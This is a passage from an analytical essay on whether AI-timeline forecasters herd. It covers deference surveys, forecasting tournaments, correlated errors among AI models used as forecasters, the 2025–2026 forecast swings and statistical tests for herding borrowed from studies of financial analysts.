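Repeated conversation makes this worse. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose Eva starts at 2030, Finn at 2040 and Gita at 2050, and their evidence is equally good, so the best combined forecast is 2040. In each round, Finn and Gita give half the weight to their own current date and half to Eva's, while Eva gives half to her own and a quarter to each of theirs. After several rounds all three settle on mid-2037, because Eva's first forecast ends up with half the total weight.

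Eva knows no more than the others, but both listen to her. When she listens to them, she also hears her own earlier opinion repeated. In 2003, Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called this kind of error persuasion bias. People can avoid it by tracing each opinion back to the original evidence, but this becomes very difficult when dozens of people have been talking for years.

### The effective number of opinions

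When forecasters make similar errors, averaging more of them helps less. Suppose each of N forecasters has errors with the same variance, s², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of their average is

s² × [1 + (N − 1) × r] ÷ N

The average of n independent forecasters would have a variance of s² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

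n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × r]

For 100 forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r, the effective number of independent forecasters never exceeds 1 ÷ r, however many people join. If each person's typical error is ten years, averaging 100 independent forecasts reduces the error to one year, but with a correlation of 0.5 it only falls to about seven years.

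A high correlation (r) between forecasters' errors doesn't prove herding, because forecasters who never read one another will make similar errors if they all rely on the same misleading benchmark. Forecasters can also agree when r is low, because r measures whether they miss in the same direction, and accurate forecasters' small errors may be unrelated. Researchers can measure r for short-range questions, but it may differ for AGI dates.

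### When deferring helps the forecaster but not the group

Averages usually have smaller random errors than individual forecasts, so deferring to the consensus often makes a forecaster more accurate. But it also means adopting the consensus's bias. Suppose a forecaster's own dates are right on average but typically miss by ten years, for a mean squared error of 100. If the consensus is five years too late on average and has a random error of four years, its mean squared error is 25 + 16 = 41, and deferring improves the forecast. If the consensus is twelve years too late on average, with the same random error, its mean squared error is 144 + 16 = 160, and deferring makes the forecast worse.

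Innocenti and Rozzi (2026), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, studied this trade-off in simulated populations. Their conformists received their own evidence but trusted it more or less, whichever brought them closer to the average belief. They became the largest group in every simulation. But the simulations regularly removed inaccurate people, which kept the average belief near the truth. No one has yet been removed from AI forecasting for getting the date of AGI wrong, so AI forecasters have less reason to trust their consensus.

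Even when deferring helps the individual, it can deprive everyone else of information. Carol was right to say "short" at 57%, but her answer didn't reveal her own clue. Banerjee calls this loss to others a "herd externality", and shows that a group may benefit from agreeing that its first few members will choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

Suppose the first eleven forecasters in the cascade example must state their own clues. Each is right 70% of the time, while most of them would have been right 74 or 75% of the time if they could follow others. But the majority of eleven independent clues is right 92% of the time, so everyone who speaks later can do at least that well, instead of 75%. In a group of 100, nine of the first eleven lose about five percentage points of accuracy each, and the 89 who speak later gain at least 17.

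Bikhchandani and Sharma show that people who cared about the whole group's results would often choose to reveal their own clues. If Carol's clue contradicted Ann's and Bob's statements, she would say "long" to let the others know, provided at least two people had yet to speak and the clues were not extremely accurate.

Only a few people in a large group need to do this. *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) describes an earlier result that the group still eventually learns the truth if the nth person independently reveals their own clue with probability proportional to 1/n. If the probability is exactly 1/n, about five of the first 100 people would do so on average, and seven or eight of the first 1,000.

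Forecasters can serve both their own accuracy and the group's by publishing an independent impression alongside the forecast they actually use. An independent impression is what they would believe before giving weight to anyone else's opinion. Readers can then combine the impressions without counting the consensus again. Forecasters need to write the impression down before reading other people's dates, because it is hard to work out afterwards what they would have thought otherwise.

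## Whom AI forecasters defer to and how much they disagree

Few people who state an AI timeline say how much of it comes from someone else. Sam Clarke raised this problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave dates had formed their own view, and that the rest were repeating what they had heard, with listeners treating each repetition as a separate opinion. Everything the community knew about timelines might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

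Clarke expected this to make people too sure of their dates, because they would think they had more evidence than they did. Groups of friends might also converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke proposed that people say whose view they are repeating. For example, someone might say they simply accept Ajeya Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about the question most.

One reader replied to Clarke with an example from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability, citing smart people they trusted. The reader asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions therefore counted for little more than one, although AI did reach that level about a year later.

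### The deference survey

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports a survey that Clarke ran at Kokotajlo's suggestion. It had 91 respondents, who were users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site with many discussions of AI risk. They ranked the three people they deferred to most, and could include themselves.

Respondents most often said they deferred to themselves and Cotra, naming each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four. Giving more points for a first choice than for a third barely changed the order.

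Some of these people relied on similar assumptions, so the five leading names represent about three lines of argument. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 timeline model in one cluster, named after the foundation Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky and MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, made up another, and Kokotajlo was alone in a third.

This partly supports Clarke's worry. The outside opinions respondents relied on came mostly from a few people, but many said they relied on their own view, which surprised Clarke. Some may have said so because it sounds better than admitting to deference, and people with their own view may have been keener to take part. Clarke also found more variety than expected in the names respondents gave, although some of the people named less often probably deferred to those named more often.

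Anyone could respond, so the 91 may not be typical even of forum users. The rankings don't show how much weight people gave to each name. Someone who relies almost entirely on their own model and someone who gives Cotra equal weight could give the same answers. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how closely they needed to examine an argument before counting it as their own.

Cotra's influence extended beyond the forums. Teams in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament summarised the arguments behind their answers, and Rose Hadshar collected these summaries in a post written with the institute. One team thought it might be wise to defer somewhat to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus, and on another question it cited Cotra, Metaculus and Karnofsky. Karnofsky's figures drew partly on Cotra's model, so anyone who treated the two as separate sources would count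 that model twice.

The survey predates ChatGPT, so the influential names have probably changed. In August 2026, Kokotajlo himself deferred partly to Lifland and Greenblatt. In November, Patel published an essay announcing a much earlier date for superintelligence, in which he thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the research and writing. Patel's forecast is therefore not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's. But he sets out the argument, so readers can judge it without trusting him or the project.

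### Whether deference makes dates later or earlier

Kokotajlo has argued that information cascades made people's timelines later. His main evidence was a poll in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), which asked readers how likely developers would be to produce transformative AI if they had the AI methods of 2020 but a trillion times more computing power. He asked for their "inside view", which leaves out other people's disagreement and the chance of having overlooked something. Kokotajlo later said these answers implied notably earlier dates than the same people's overall views.

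Cotra's 2020 model put the probability in question at about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that raising it to 80% would move the model's median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

The poll is weak evidence of a cascade. Its respondents had just read an essay arguing for a high answer, and Kokotajlo soon met people who gave lower ones. His inside view was 99%, which he called "obviously overconfident", and his overall answer was 90%. He said he lowered it both to allow for unknown problems and to defer to others, so deference explains only part of the difference.

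Deference also makes a group's average date later only if people give extra weight to those with late dates or defer to someone outside the group. If three people favour 2030, 2040 and 2050 and each moves halfway to the average, the average is still 2040. Kokotajlo's readers may well have been deferring to Cotra or to surveys of AI researchers, whose dates were later. That would be a mistake only if those sources deserved less weight than the readers gave them, and we can't tell that from a poll of the readers.

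Kokotajlo also pointed out that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet. Some feared that explaining their reasons would help someone build dangerous AI, and others knew that the public found such dates strange. Their silence may have been important at the time, but the argument is much weaker now that company leaders and the AI Futures Project publish very early dates.

In the same discussion, another forum user worried about a cascade in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo had called twenty years or more "long timelines", and this user thought the label made an unusual opinion sound like the consensus. Cotra's report, the most thorough study available, had a median about 35 years away. Kokotajlo and the user agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

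Critics have since made the stronger charge that members of the community persuade one another to expect AGI earlier and earlier. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025 that the community was insular and intolerant of disagreement, with members quoting one another ever shorter timelines, from ten years to five, three and then two. A commenter on Clarke's post had suggested one way this could happen. Members who distrust a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus may treat his doubts about AI as a reason to expect AGI even sooner.

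These critics' account is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Dates would also have become earlier if each person had reacted separately to better AI models, and the researcher survey's HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Neither Kokotajlo nor the critics have compared what people believed before and after hearing others' dates, which could settle whether hearing them moves forecasts earlier or later.

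When experts disagree, deferring to all of them mostly widens a forecast and may not push it in one direction. One forum commenter in 2026 gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts into account made the commenter's median somewhat later but also raised the chance of a very early date.

### A tournament that changed few minds

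If forecasters readily copied one another, months of discussion should bring their forecasts together. The 2022 tournament gave them many opportunities to influence each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, superforecasters or experts, and could revise their answers. The two types also debated each other, and most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

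According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were meant to produce agreement, but mostly didn't. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Few minds changed even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

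Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI at the end of the tournament:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| He affirms it by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of a single AI system that passes four set tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and nine gave a date for the tests. The size of the gap also depends on the question. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 25%. Both figures are lower than the same groups' forecasts for 2050 in the table, and the gap is 12 percentage points instead of 25. The later survey had more respondents, offered no prizes, and used a stricter definition of AGI, requiring AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as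 much as that would.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, since nobody would prove them wrong about the distant future for decades. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement also blamed the format. One said their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another wanted calls instead of written comments. People may influence one another much more when they share an office or a group of friends.

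The tournament is good evidence that superforecasters and experts don't simply copy each other, but it can't rule out herding within each group. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which links many of the experts to the community that worried Clarke.

Forecasters can also defer too little. Superforecasters were further off than experts on the four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored, so they would have done better by deferring more to the experts.

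Newcomers seem easier to influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. These results don't show that the newcomers were herding, because the talk's arguments may have persuaded them, and the estimates were of risk rather than timelines. But they suggest that studies of well-known forecasters could miss herding among newcomers.

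### How far apart forecasters are now

Well-informed people still disagreed about timelines in late 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. These are different events, so the thirteen-year gap is only a rough measure of their disagreement.

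Answering the same question, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, so two independent results, each twice as likely if Kokotajlo is right, would bring Erdil to 50%.

The two forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without more computing power or new data from the real world. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too weak to justify confidence. Each can explain why they haven't adopted the other's date.

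Erdil's forecast has moved much earlier, however. Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", which implies about 2055. Erdil's new median is about fifteen years earlier, although it is for full automation, which may not mean quite the same thing as AGI. So forecasters can keep disagreeing while their dates all move in the same direction.

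A podcast host who wants a good debate will choose guests who disagree, so two guests can't represent the whole field. A wide spread of forecasts rules out a single herd around one date, but forecasters could still form two herds, one around 2027 and another around 2040.

An individual forecaster's uncertainty is often wider than the gap between different people's forecasts. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord reasons that when equally informed people disagree, none of them should assume they are right. This form of deference leads to a broader forecast than hearing only one side and copying its date.

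### Social influence and accuracy

If forecasters do influence one another, it isn't obvious that their average gets worse. Two well-known experiments reached different conclusions.

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had students in Zurich answer factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. Students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's answers between rounds. Those students gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their average answer did not reliably improve.

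In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a much larger experiment online. Seeing other people's estimates made the group's average more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. But when everyone else saw the estimates of one person at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right.

An example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the true number is 110 and three people guess 100, 140 and 180, for an average of 140. If each moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 120, 140 and 160. The average is still 140, and the range no longer includes the true number. But suppose the person who guessed 100 knows more about the subject and moves only a tenth of the way, to 104, while the others still move halfway. The average then falls to about 135. Influence helps here because the most accurate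 person moves the least, which is the pattern Becker and colleagues found.

The two teams agree that influence makes people's answers more similar, but disagree about whether it usually improves the average. One person's dominance can't explain the difference, because the Zurich students who saw others' answers all had equal influence. The Zurich experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

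Becker and colleagues' more hopeful result may not carry over to AGI dates. People often have some idea of whether they know a fact, but nobody has had feedback on AGI forecasts, so the most stubborn forecasters may not be the most accurate. The deference survey's results also look more like the network with one person at the centre. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI had moved from 2050 to 2040 by 2022. People who simply accepted Cotra's date would have moved ten years too, and the average of their forecasts would have been no more accurate than Cotra's alone.

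### Stating an independent impression

Some forecasters try to limit these problems by publishing an independent impression alongside their overall view, as Kokotajlo did with his 99% and 90%.

Suppose three forecasters have independent impressions of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each gives half the weight to the group's average. Their overall views are 2035, 2040 and 2045. A reader who sees only those dates will think the forecasters disagree half as much as they do. If the reader uses the spread to judge how reliable the average is, it will look as reliable as the average of twelve forecasters with the original spread, because halving the error of an average normally takes four times as many people.

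An independent impression can include arguments learned from others, but a commenter on the 2022 post warned that people often think they have assessed an argument when they are mostly trusting the speaker. This can happen when they hear a technical reason why AGI is ten years away. The commenter added that listeners rarely hear the counterarguments, because the speaker chose what to tell them.

Publishing two numbers can't remove that influence, because two people who have read the same essays and talked to the same friends may honestly report "independent impressions" that are far from independent of each other.

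Another advantage of keeping one's own model is knowing how to revise a forecast when a new result comes out. Someone who abandons their model and adopts Cotra's date may get a better forecast today, but they have to wait for Cotra to update it.

Some forecasters go further and publish only a forecast close to their independent impression. The commenter who expected automated AI research within five years does this to avoid starting a cascade, although it can mislead readers who want the most accurate date.

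### Asking the same AI models

Forecasters can now also consult AI models. If many consult the same few models, their forecasts could share errors even if they never speak to one another.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. With a correlation of 0.77, asking all three models is worth about 1.2 independent opinions (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)).

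This correlation overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who separately said 50% on every question would have identical errors and a correlation of 1, only because neither could foresee the outcomes. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same 568 questions.

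Spiro also tested whether the models influenced human forecasts, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but also towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of influence, though the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

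Spiro's study also covers too early a period to show much about forecasters today. It compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and none of the three models existed. Metaculus users then had little reason to trust AI, and even the later models in Spiro's test were far less accurate than the site's combined forecasts. AI models probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, so deferring to AI has become much more reasonable, and more people are likely to do it.

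AI models learn from public writing, including years of posts by people who forecast AI. A forecaster who asks a model when AGI will arrive may therefore get a blend of Cotra's, Kokotajlo's and other familiar dates, with no indication of their sources. This makes it much harder to follow Clarke's advice to ask people whom they are deferring to.

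## Whether the shared swings of 2025 and 2026 were herding

AI forecasters have changed direction together twice since the start of 2025. Many had moved their forecasts earlier after OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. During 2025 most of those who revised their forecasts moved them later, and in early 2026 they moved them earlier again. Copying could explain both changes, but so could a series of public results that everyone followed.

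### The two turns

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system shows both swings. 80,000 Hours gives the question's median forecast for the start of 2025 and for January 2026. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, saved copies of the question page in February and March. The last date below is the one Metaculus listed in June.

| When | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
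| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 |

The median moved 28 months later over 2025. If users assumed the same chance of arrival each year, the passage of time alone would account for 12 of those months.

The move back was smaller. The median was 14 months earlier in mid-March than in January, but only 9 months earlier by June. About a hundred people had joined the question since February, so newcomers may account for some of the change. The question also requires general robotic skill, which better coding models do little to provide.

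Named forecasters revised in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts forecasters who have published at least two precise forecasts: 13 people, Metaculus, and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI forecasting tools. Among those who revised during 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

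The chart is a rough guide. Its author picked people who seemed to have the best track records, and admits that its definition of AGI is a stretch for some of them, such as Kokotajlo, whose forecasts in those months were for an automated coder. The chart also rounds every forecast to one of four dates, so one published in January 2026 can appear under late 2025. If somebody pushed their forecast back that January, the change would then count towards the 2025 pattern instead of as an exception to the 2026 one. At least four of the 13 people have worked with the AI Futures Project. People who hadn't changed their minds also had little reason to publish again.

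### Why unanimity is weak evidence

Suppose eight forecasters revised their timelines in early 2026. If each had moved earlier or later at random, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be less than 1% (2 × 0.5⁸). Agreement like that is unlikely to be coincidence, but it doesn't favour herding over shared evidence as the explanation.

All eight had seen the same new models. If each of them independently had a 99% chance of moving to an earlier date in response, all eight would do so 92% of the time. With a 95% chance each, all eight would do so 66% of the time.

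Suppose herding would have guaranteed that all eight moved earlier. If each had a 99% chance of moving earlier when reading the evidence independently, their agreement is 1.08 times as likely under herding as under independent reading, and someone who began with a 50% probability of herding should move to 52%. If that chance was 95%, their agreement is 1.5 times as likely under herding, and the same person should move to 60%.

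Where forecasters ended up is better evidence of whether they herded. Herding pulls people towards the consensus, so those who already have unusually early dates should move later, or at least avoid moving earlier. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, while Metaculus's stayed in the 2030s. The two forecasts concern different milestones, but copying the Metaculus crowd would have moved his date later. He may still have been following a smaller group, such as his own colleagues.

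### Evidence, hype and overshooting

80,000 Hours says that forecasts moved later in 2025 mainly because of what people learned about reasoning models. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many people had hoped that the skills would spread to messier tasks, like booking a flight or organising an event, but they mostly didn't. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this failure had ruled out one route to very fast progress and led them to expect AGI later.

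The gains also looked hard to repeat. More than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think about each question. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every ordinary question a hundred minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as earlier training on human text, because a model can write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right.

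A forecaster could act on such reasons without knowing anyone else's forecast. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, calculated that time horizons would have to double every 96 days for AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That was about twice as fast as the long-run trend, and Greenblatt gave it roughly a 25% chance.

Early 2026 brought evidence in the other direction. On the same day in February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both much better than earlier models at coding and at long, multi-step tasks. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced in one hour a prototype of software that her colleagues had spent a year working out how to build.

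80,000 Hours nevertheless thinks that some of the renewed excitement was "hype feeding on itself". It thinks opinion had probably become too calm by October 2025 and too urgent by February 2026, and points out that AI kept improving steadily while opinion swung. On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in line with the faster trend.

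This is good evidence against critics who said AI progress had stopped. It is weaker evidence against someone who pushed their AGI forecast out by two years, because they could accept that progress was fast in 2025 and still doubt that companies could repeat those gains.

Those doubts were partly mistaken. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, so a model that is too expensive at first soon becomes affordable. Ord's estimate of a millionth also relied on little data, all of it from early reasoning models. Forecasters who used Ord's analysis may all have made the same mistake without copying anybody's date.

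The median can also overshoot without herding, if forecasters working alone all react too strongly to a new model. Herding towards an existing consensus usually makes the median move too little, because the consensus consists of forecasts people made before the news. Herding would produce an overshoot only if people followed the few who had just revised their forecasts.

That may have happened in early 2025, when *AI 2027* attracted enormous attention. 80,000 Hours is sure that the coverage changed the mood. But *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arriving about a year and a half earlier than its writers expected, so readers who adopted the story's date out of respect for the writers were deferring to a forecast the writers didn't hold.

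Later events cast doubt on the claim that forecasters overshot in early 2026. In February, 80,000 Hours thought nobody knew whether AI progress had sped up. Epoch AI and METR have since found signs that it had, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in August and November. If those newer forecasts are closer to the truth, forecasters revised too little in the spring, especially the Metaculus crowd, which made only a modest revision during what 80,000 Hours called a full reversal of mood.

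### A test based on errors

Once outcomes are known, forecasters' errors can help separate herding from shared evidence. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test for financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and can see the forecasts other analysts have already published.

The test assumes that an honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, wherever the consensus is. Suppose the consensus forecast for a benchmark score is 60%, and a forecaster's best estimate after considering everything, including the consensus, is 70%. The score should then be equally likely to land above or below 70%. If the forecaster herds and publishes 65%, the score is more likely to land above 65% than below it.

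Researchers collect many forecasts and calculate

S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low)

S is 0.5 if forecasts are honest, lower if forecasters herd, and higher if they anti-herd, meaning they exaggerate their differences from the consensus. The table assumes that the errors in honest estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

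| Forecasters' behaviour | Above consensus and too high | Below consensus and too low | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Move 5 points towards the consensus | 31% | 31% | 0.31 |
| Move 5 points away from the consensus | 69% | 69% | 0.69 |
| Honest, but every score is 10 points higher than expected | 16% | 84% | 0.50 |
| Move 5 points towards the consensus, with the same surprise | 7% | 69% | 0.38 |

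Shared evidence doesn't lower S, because forecasters who use it properly are still equally likely to forecast too high or too low. A surprise that affects every question doesn't lower it either. In the fourth row, an unexpectedly good year for AI makes the high forecasts look better and the low ones worse, and these effects cancel.

But the fifth row shows that a common surprise makes herding harder to detect, and a large enough surprise makes it undetectable. If every score beats the consensus, every below-consensus forecast is too low. The second share is then 100%, so S can't fall below 0.5 however much people herd. The same is true of any single question on which everyone saw the same consensus. A useful test therefore needs many questions, with some outcomes above the consensus and some below it.

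### What economists found

Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts anti-herd. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) found that German analysts do too, with an S of about 0.6 for 1994 to 2005. If typical errors were 10 points, as in the table, an S of 0.6 would mean that analysts exaggerated by about 2.5 points. Analysts exaggerated more when more of them followed the same company, as they would if they were competing for attention.

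The German result also held for companies on the Neuer Markt, an exchange for young technology firms, during the dot-com bubble, when many people assumed that analysts were copying one another's optimism. A boom in technology forecasts can therefore look like herding even when forecasters are exaggerating their differences.

The evidence for anti-herding is less secure than it looks, because carelessness can produce the same result. S rises if someone accidentally types a forecast 10 points too high, because that forecast will probably be above both the consensus and the outcome. Clements (2018) proves in *Do macro-forecasters herd?* that random differences between forecasters push a closely related test towards anti-herding.

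The same carelessness produces false signs of herding in another common test, which checks whether people who were above the consensus later revise downwards. Someone whose forecast was accidentally high will usually lower it next time, even without looking at anyone else's. Clements found little sign of either behaviour in American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013.

The two kinds of test conflict in practice. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied three decades of forecasts for nine currencies. Their revision tests suggested herding in 86% of cases when they compared each forecaster with the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used an older consensus that the forecaster could certainly have seen. Their error tests found herding in about 18% of cases, anti-herding in 31% and neither in 51%. They conclude that currency forecasters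 mostly just disagree, with a good deal of noise.

AI researchers' answers vary greatly with the wording of a question, so their forecasts probably contain plenty of noise, which raises S. An S above 0.5 would therefore be hard to interpret, but an S well below 0.5 would be stronger evidence of herding. It would still not be conclusive because, as Naujoks and colleagues note, forecasters who stay too close to the last published figure can also produce a low S. For example, an AI forecaster who expects a large jump in a score but is reluctant to predict a result far above the current record would look like a herder.

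Stock analysts do seem to herd when they have only a few options. Jegadeesh and Kim studied recommendations to buy or sell shares in *Do Analysts Herd?*. Prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved towards it. This suggests that investors expect analysts to follow one another, and that they give more weight to recommendations that break from the consensus. The finding fits the theory of cascades, in which coarse statements hide what each person privately knows. People who say only that they have "short timelines" may therefore herd more than those who publish full forecasts.

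### AI questions that could be used

Metaculus is the most promising source. Its June listing shows that 109 people had forecast what the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure of AI ability, would be on 31 August 2026. On another question, 143 people had forecast the highest scores on several benchmarks before September 2026. Both deadlines have passed. The site's records could show what the consensus was when each person forecast.

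Yes-or-no questions are unsuitable for a test that assumes an honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low. A forecast of 70% is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so an honest forecaster who gives 70% expects to be too low 70% of the time.

The AI results from the 2022 tournament are little use for testing whether experts herd. The scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all beat the experts' expectations, so S would probably be at least 0.5 whether or not the experts had herded.

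AI Digest's survey for 2025 is better in this respect, because five of the seven outcomes discussed earlier were above the median forecast and two were below it. Researchers would have to know which other forecasts respondents had seen before answering. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that people who expected HLMI early tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so researchers could also use the survey to test whether the early and late camps exaggerate their differences.

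None of this would test forecasts of AGI itself, which people may shade towards their colleagues' dates even if they forecast benchmarks honestly.

### Spread, order and quiet periods

Researchers can look for other signs of herding without waiting for AGI. One is a shrinking spread of forecasts, but shared evidence can shrink the spread by exactly as much. Satopaa (2021) models experts who combine private and public evidence and may also want to agree with one another. Suppose again that private evidence points to 2030 and equally reliable public evidence points to 2040, so an honest expert says 2035. In Satopaa's model, an expert who cares equally about accuracy and agreement gives the private evidence a weight of one third instead of one half, and says late 2036. But an honest expert would also say late 2036 if the public evidence were twice as reliable as the private evidence.

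The Metaculus forecast has narrowed. In October 2025, the middle half of its probability covered almost 17 years. By June 2026 it covered about 12, from March 2029 to June 2041. This could mean that users were following one another, that the new models had settled some disagreements, or that individual users had become more certain.

Whatever the cause, a narrow spread of forecasts is a poor measure of how accurate the consensus is. In *Copycats and Common Swings*, Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002) found that professional economic forecasters were drawn towards the average of the group's previous forecasts. They also warn that such a group can converge on the wrong value, and that readers should not treat the spread as the consensus's margin of error.

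The spread of forecasts tells us more about herding when something other than news changes it. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* examines mergers between brokerage firms, which change the number of analysts following a company. In theory, adding forecasters should narrow the spread if they benefit from agreeing and widen it if they benefit from standing out. The study found strong evidence of an incentive to herd, contrary to what Bernhardt and colleagues' results would suggest.

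The order of revisions doesn't settle whether forecasters are herding. If a well-known forecaster moves first and others follow, they may be copying, but *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* points out that they may also be reacting to the same news at different speeds. The AI Futures Project and Patel both announced earlier dates in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Whichever published first, both could have been responding to that report.

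A better time to look for herding is a period with no important AI news. If a prominent person publishes an earlier date in such a week and other forecasts move towards it, new results can't be the reason. But that person may have offered a good new argument, so researchers would learn most from cases in which someone announced a date without explaining it. Serious forecasters rarely do that, and few weeks now pass without important AI news.

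### Sealed first forecasts

An experiment can avoid these problems by asking people for a forecast before they see anyone else's. Da and Huang did this in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015) on Estimize, a website where professionals, students and other volunteers forecast company earnings. They first studied 1,317 earnings announcements using records of which pages each user had viewed. Users who had looked at other people's forecasts gave too little weight to their own information. This made their individual forecasts more accurate but the group's average less accurate. The effect was stronger when the page included forecasts from influential users.

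People who look at others' forecasts may differ from people who don't, perhaps because they know less. So in 2015 Da and Huang worked with Estimize to hide other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had submitted their own "sealed" forecast, which they could then revise. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the sealed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten, less accurate for two, and tied for one. If both averages had been equally good, a result at least this favourable to the sealed forecasts would have had about a 2% chance, leaving out the tie. Estimize changed its whole site to sealed forecasts that November.

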